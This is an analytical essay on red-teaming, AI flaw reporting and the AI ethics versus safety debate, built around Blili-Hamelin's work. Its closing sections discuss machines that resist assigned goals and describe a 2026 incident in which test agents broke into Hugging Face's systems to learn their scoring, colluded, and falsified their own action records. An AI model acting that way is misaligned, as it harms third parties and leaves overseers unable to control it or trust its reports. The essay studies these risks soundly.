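Another objection is that open-ended methods give results nobody can compare. If nurses find 40 faults in one chatbot and lawyers find 25 in another, we can't conclude that the second is safer. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede something close to this. They say that an account of intelligence that depends on context may make it harder to compare systems used in different contexts, and that whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on one's goals. The red-teaming report contains a better answer. Paras distinguished red-teaming, which discovers a problem, from later measurement, which establishes how widespread it is. He compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID test, where a positive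 result probably means you have a problem but a negative one doesn't mean you are safe. On this view, results from open-ended testing don't need to be comparable if someone measures the problems afterwards. But Paras also said that measuring one problem first delays work on the others, so people still have to decide which harms are most urgent.

The hardest objection is that laypeople can't test for specialised dangers such as weapons. A layperson can recognise an insulting picture but can't tell whether a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Zhì, an expert on AI governance, complained more generally that companies were relying on "people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should trust their results. The red-teaming report replies to the general complaint by distinguishing expertise in AI, expertise in a field such as medicine, and knowledge of a culture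 from the inside, and argues that testing needs all three. Neither the report nor *Unsocial Intelligence* replies directly to the objection about weapons.

The objection seems correct about testing, and RAND's method, which uses trained researchers and a comparison group, is better suited to the task than a public contest. But that doesn't necessarily mean specialists should make every decision about weapons risks. A company that makes its model refuse more questions about chemistry may stop a few dangerous people and frustrate many teachers and students. Toxicologists can estimate the danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much inconvenience the rest of us should accept to reduce it.

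### Reporting flaws from outside

Participation also depends on what happens when someone finds a fault uninvited. Singh and colleagues favour coordinated disclosure for serious flaws, a practice from computer security in which the finder tells the owner and allows time for a fix before going public. The practice doesn't transfer perfectly to AI because, as Zhì pointed out, there is often no definitive patch for a model, so a finder who waits for one could wait indefinitely.

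*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a large group of computer scientists and policy experts, contains a more detailed plan. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the group proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of good conduct for testers. It also calls for companies to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, and for a central body to pass reports on to every affected developer. A central body would be useful because models often share training data or designs, so a flaw in one is likely to occur in others. Stanford HAI names Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and Percy Liang as authors but doesn't mention Blili-Hamelin, so its account doesn't establish whether he was a co-author. The plan overlaps with the "safe harbor" paper that he and Longpre wrote with others in 2024.

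Part of it now exists as a prototype. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Their survey of 12 existing reporting systems had found that they collected different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. FLARE-AI requires answers to only six questions, with up to 30 for people who can say more, and prepares one report for several developers and databases, including AVID. At its launch in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

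In 2026, Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that the database would now concentrate on general-purpose AI, including agents and the software around models, and that it had added 277 reports. Two of the changes affect who defines a failure. AVID no longer adds new entries as "vulnerabilities", because the field has no agreed definition of the term, and files every new submission as a report. Its own classification by security, ethics and performance is now one option among several, so a security team and a policy team can sort the same evidence differently. The redesign fits Blili-Hamelin's views well, and profile pages list him as AVID's taxonomy lead, but Majumdar doesn't mention him and there is no good reason to credit him with it.

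A flexible classification can't make up for missing reports. According to Majumdar, the new entries come from catalogues of software flaws, automated testing tools and a few technology companies. None is an obvious place for a customer like Moffatt to complain. But AVID does accept outside submissions, and a new tool can draft a report from a single web address, which should make it easier for people without technical training to report the failures they encounter.

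## Present harms, existential risk and the ethics versus safety divide

Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors rarely mention human extinction, and mostly do so while arguing about something else. Any account of their view of extinction risk has to rest on a few brief remarks and footnotes.

### Extinction in the joint papers

The most pointed remark is in *Unsocial Intelligence*, where Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the best shared standards for AI might depend on whether we think "so-called 'existential risk'" is the biggest risk, in contrast to ongoing harms. A footnote recommends commentary "on how policymakers are over-focused on existential risk". The scare quotes, and the word "how" where a neutral writer would have put "whether", show that the authors lean towards thinking existential risk gets too much attention. But someone who feared extinction could still accept the point about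 standards.

Other passages are milder. The authors point out that the Levels of AGI researchers rejected one definition because it might introduce "alignment risks", roughly the danger that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They don't dispute the danger, but they complain that the researchers never said at the outset that avoiding it was one of their purposes. They also warn that some AGI sceptics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, risk treating the idea as more uniform than it is.

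In the red-teaming report, Singh and colleagues object that public debate treats AI and society as adversaries, with AI as an outside force from which society needs protection. Extinction is their most extreme example, but they include fears about automation and disinformation, so the criticism also applies to some campaigns on the ethics side. They report a worry among elected officials, government staff and civil society groups that government AI safety agencies would prioritise "theoretical AI risks" over the full range of harms. They acknowledge that they aren't neutral, since their own organisations want governments to address that full range.

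Yet they define AI safety broadly, adopting the British government's phrase "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The failures they list range from failures of privacy and fairness to helping weapons spread. From safety engineering they take the aim of minimising losses that stakeholders consider critical, which would surely include extinction. They want the experts who disagree about red-teaming to move "from disputes to experimentation".

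In the ICML paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn about self-interested dystopian talk. Their warning is a reason to be suspicious of some people who voice the fear, but the fear can still be well founded even if it serves someone's interests.

None of these texts argues that extinction is impossible or estimates how likely it is. The closest thing to a general view of AI risk in Blili-Hamelin's own name is a second-hand summary by Lasse Rindom, host of the podcast The Only Constant. According to Rindom, Blili-Hamelin says that AI risk, like intelligence, has both descriptive and normative elements. On that view, the chance of an accident is a matter of fact, but people also need values to decide which losses count and how to rank them.

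### Research on the divide

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) goes much further than the ethics side's complaint that treating AGI as destiny makes it seem more urgent than questions such as democratic governance. One piece of evidence is the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point to influence on European policy, such as the European Commission's choice of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. These examples show that the safety side has money and influence, but they don't show that it displaces other work. That depends on what the funders and officials would have done instead, and some donors might never have paid for research on biased hiring software.

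Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this complaint the distraction argument. They pair it with the scoping argument, the complaint that the ethics side's calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. To measure how far apart the camps are, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

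The sorting was rather crude, though. By the same keyword count, 51% of authors in that network used terms from both lists, so the camps may differ more in their co-authors than in their topics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, directly examined the subject matter of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences, including FAccT, where *Making Intelligence* appeared. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The researchers used software to find common topics in the titles and abstracts, and one of them then labelled each paper by hand with up to three risks and up to three ways of reducing them.

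The ethics papers dealt mostly with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content. The safety papers dealt most often with faults in how developers design and evaluate systems, and catastrophe was one concern among several. Both groups covered opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two groups also grew more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar. Their sample left out blog posts, where researchers discuss much of the newest safety work, so it may understate the interest in extinction risk.

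Both the ethics and safety camps share Blili-Hamelin's complaint about benchmarks, but participatory methods, his usual remedy, appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways of handling the quarrel: attacking the other side, ignoring it, working alongside it without discussing the differences, and "critical bridging", in which people state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. Joint red-teaming is one of their examples of bridging, so the red-teaming report's call for experiments fits this approach well. But bridging also requires people to argue about what divides them, and a footnote about over-focused policymakers is not such an argument. A researcher worried about extinction could raise at least four objections that the joint papers don't answer directly.

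### Pluralism and irreversible harm

The ICML paper calls for the field to pursue many goals without letting any single one dominate. This is a good way to choose between research on translation and research on medical imaging, because a mistake wastes some money and people can correct it later. A mistake that led to extinction would end every other project too, and nobody would be left to correct it. *Unsocial Intelligence* faces the same difficulty because it relies on Dewey's and Anderson's account of democracy, which depends on people revising their decisions after they have seen the consequences.

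Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that the climate crisis may call for strong consensus, but they don't explain what qualifies a problem for this exception. Presumably climate change qualifies because the damage is grave, hard to reverse and beyond any one group's power to prevent. If so, someone who thinks AI could cause extinction can claim the same exception.

The best reply is an inference from the paper's recommendations. Countries can agree to limit warming and still pursue wind power, nuclear power and better insulation. Likewise, researchers could agree that nobody should build a system likely to kill everyone, while trying many ways to prevent that and studying other problems too. Pluralism is especially useful when nobody knows which safety method will work. Preventing extinction therefore doesn't have to be the field's only goal. Funders would still have to decide how to divide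 their budgets, which depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Evidence and the cost of error

*Unsocial Intelligence* applies the principle of inductive risk to definitions of AGI. Under this principle, the consequences of being wrong should affect how much evidence we demand. A water company, for example, should warn its customers about a possible poison on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the water safe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI that favours some tasks or people over others could have large social effects, and that social and political values should therefore influence which definition we accept.

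The same principle supports precaution about extinction. Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of taking a precaution against it. If the precaution is certain to work, it is worth taking once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. If it works only one time in ten, the chance has to exceed 1 in 100. Most people would consider extinction far more than 1,000 times as bad as the burden of a safety test, so on this reasoning we should act on quite weak evidence.

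The authors don't discuss this use of the principle, so the reply is again inferred. Precautions can also do harm. A law that let only a few approved companies train powerful models might make an accident less likely but also make those companies more powerful. A regulator whose inspectors spend their time on hypothetical systems may miss a benefits agency that is wrongly cutting people off. Inductive risk requires us to count these errors too, and to have some evidence of how likely each harm is. Otherwise we could justify opposite policies by imagining one disaster that AI causes and another that only AI could prevent.

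This is a good answer to anyone who argues from a tiny probability of an enormous loss. It has little force against someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 20. Blili-Hamelin and that person would have to argue about the evidence, and the joint papers don't contain that argument.

### How much "safety" should cover

The red-teaming report's broad definition of safety raises a different worry. If biased images and engineered pandemics are both safety problems, a company can fix only the biased images and still claim that its model is safer.

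*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the use of the word "safety" has spread. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. People now also use the word for systemic injustice, emotional wellbeing and existential risk. The paper quotes the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli see drawbacks in this broader use, including quarrels within the field, but also a benefit, since developers may have to spell out which harms they have considered and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

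They count existential risk as one of the additions, which is a difficulty for anyone defending an original, narrow meaning centred on extinction. But it is debatable whether existential risk was an addition, because human extinction is also a harm to human health.

Singh and colleagues don't address dilution, but their definition of safety suggests a reply. If safety means minimising the losses that stakeholders consider critical, someone has to decide which losses are critical. The category can therefore be broad without giving everything in it equal weight, just as an emergency department treats sprained ankles but sees heart attacks first.

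Who does the ranking then matters a great deal. Blili-Hamelin's papers favour giving a say to the people a system affects, but future generations, who would lose the most from extinction, can't attend a citizens' assembly. An assembly could ask some of its members to speak for them, but the joint papers don't propose this.

### Danger without a definition of AGI

Much of Blili-Hamelin's criticism is about AGI, but many arguments about catastrophe don't depend on that concept. A program that was very good at hacking computers could do enormous damage without being good at anything else. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note that Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a standard source for the worry about extinction, denies that human-level intelligence or superintelligence has to be general. Bostrom asks whether machines can match or outdo people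 at achieving goals, and he leaves open what mix of abilities this would take.

The authors answer that Bostrom still makes a value choice, because he presumes that the aim is to reproduce what human intelligence can achieve as a tool. This is a fair criticism of people who want to build such a machine, but it has less force against people who fear one, since they can call a machine intelligent without approving of it.

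A better reply, which the authors don't make in this form, would be to welcome people dropping AGI and being specific. Someone who fears AI-assisted break-ins can describe what a system would have to do and test for it. Being specific would improve safety research, but this reply concedes the main point of the objection. Someone can accept every criticism of AGI in the ICML paper and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe.

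### Machines that question their goals

Bostrom's approach is an example of what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His best-known illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to fill the world with paperclips, and which could be brilliant at this even though the goal is plainly not worthwhile.

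Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors think this leaves out the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, which could count as intelligence. An agent with that ability could judge the goals others assign to it and, if it found them worthless, decide "how or whether to resist". They ask whether we want machines that are "completely subservient" or machines that can help us choose our goals. They call this a question of values and don't answer it outright, but they praise dissent throughout the paper, so they probably prefer machines that can help.

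Researchers concerned with human control would object strongly. When a machine resists an instruction, its developers can't easily tell whether it has noticed something they missed or has acquired bad values. If its values are bad, the developers need to be able to stop it, but a machine that resists assignments may also resist being stopped.

Changing the definition of intelligence wouldn't reduce the danger. If we decided that the paperclip machine isn't truly intelligent because its goal is foolish, it would still make paperclips just as effectively. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of skill and goals are possible, so a new definition can't refute it.

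The authors could reply by distinguishing dissent from resistance. A nurse who thinks a prescription is wrong can question it, or refuse to give the drug, without secretly changing the dose. A machine could likewise object and leave the decision to a person. This reply is inferred, and it is more cautious than the paper's remark about resisting, but it would preserve most of what the authors seem to want: machines and people working out goals together.

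### The 2026 agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the ICML paper's co-authors were working at Hugging Face when the paper appeared.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Through an oversight, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how their test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some also falsified small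 parts of the records of their own actions.

The investigation had limits, though they affect the details more than the central facts. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, but METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted.

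The attack on Hugging Face makes one kind of loss of control a present harm, since the company suffered a break-in that nobody had ordered. The officials and campaigners in the red-teaming report contrasted "theoretical" risks with present ones, which was natural in 2025. Extinction is still theoretical, but agents have now knowingly exceeded their assignments, cooperated and tampered with the evidence. The attack illustrates Bengio's argument, made in an interview with the podcast Obsolete, that loss of control doesn't have to be existential to be worth worrying about and that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one.

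It is less clear how far the Hugging Face attack supports the fear of extinction. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, giving a personal opinion, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. The attack supports part of the case for catastrophic risk, because it shows that capable agents can pursue a score by means their developers never sanctioned, and can organise themselves to do so. It doesn't show that the agents sought power for its own sake or could have withstood a determined human response. They also made the basic mistake of going to great lengths to get round a check on their methods that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

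The incident seems to support some of Blili-Hamelin's ideas. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, he and his colleagues asked whether measuring agents in more social settings would lead to fewer unexpected harms. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have missed much of the danger. The incident also happened partly because of how people had set up the test, including the impossible tasks and the failed isolation. Red-teaming in the broad sense is meant to find such problems.

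The suggestion that machines might question their goals is harder to assess. These agents were hardly subservient, but they pursued a passing score much as the instrumental view would predict. An agent with good judgement about goals might have stopped when it saw what pursuing the score involved. But developers would need a reliable way to tell good judgement from bad before letting agents act on it, and in this case they hadn't managed to keep the agents separate from each other.
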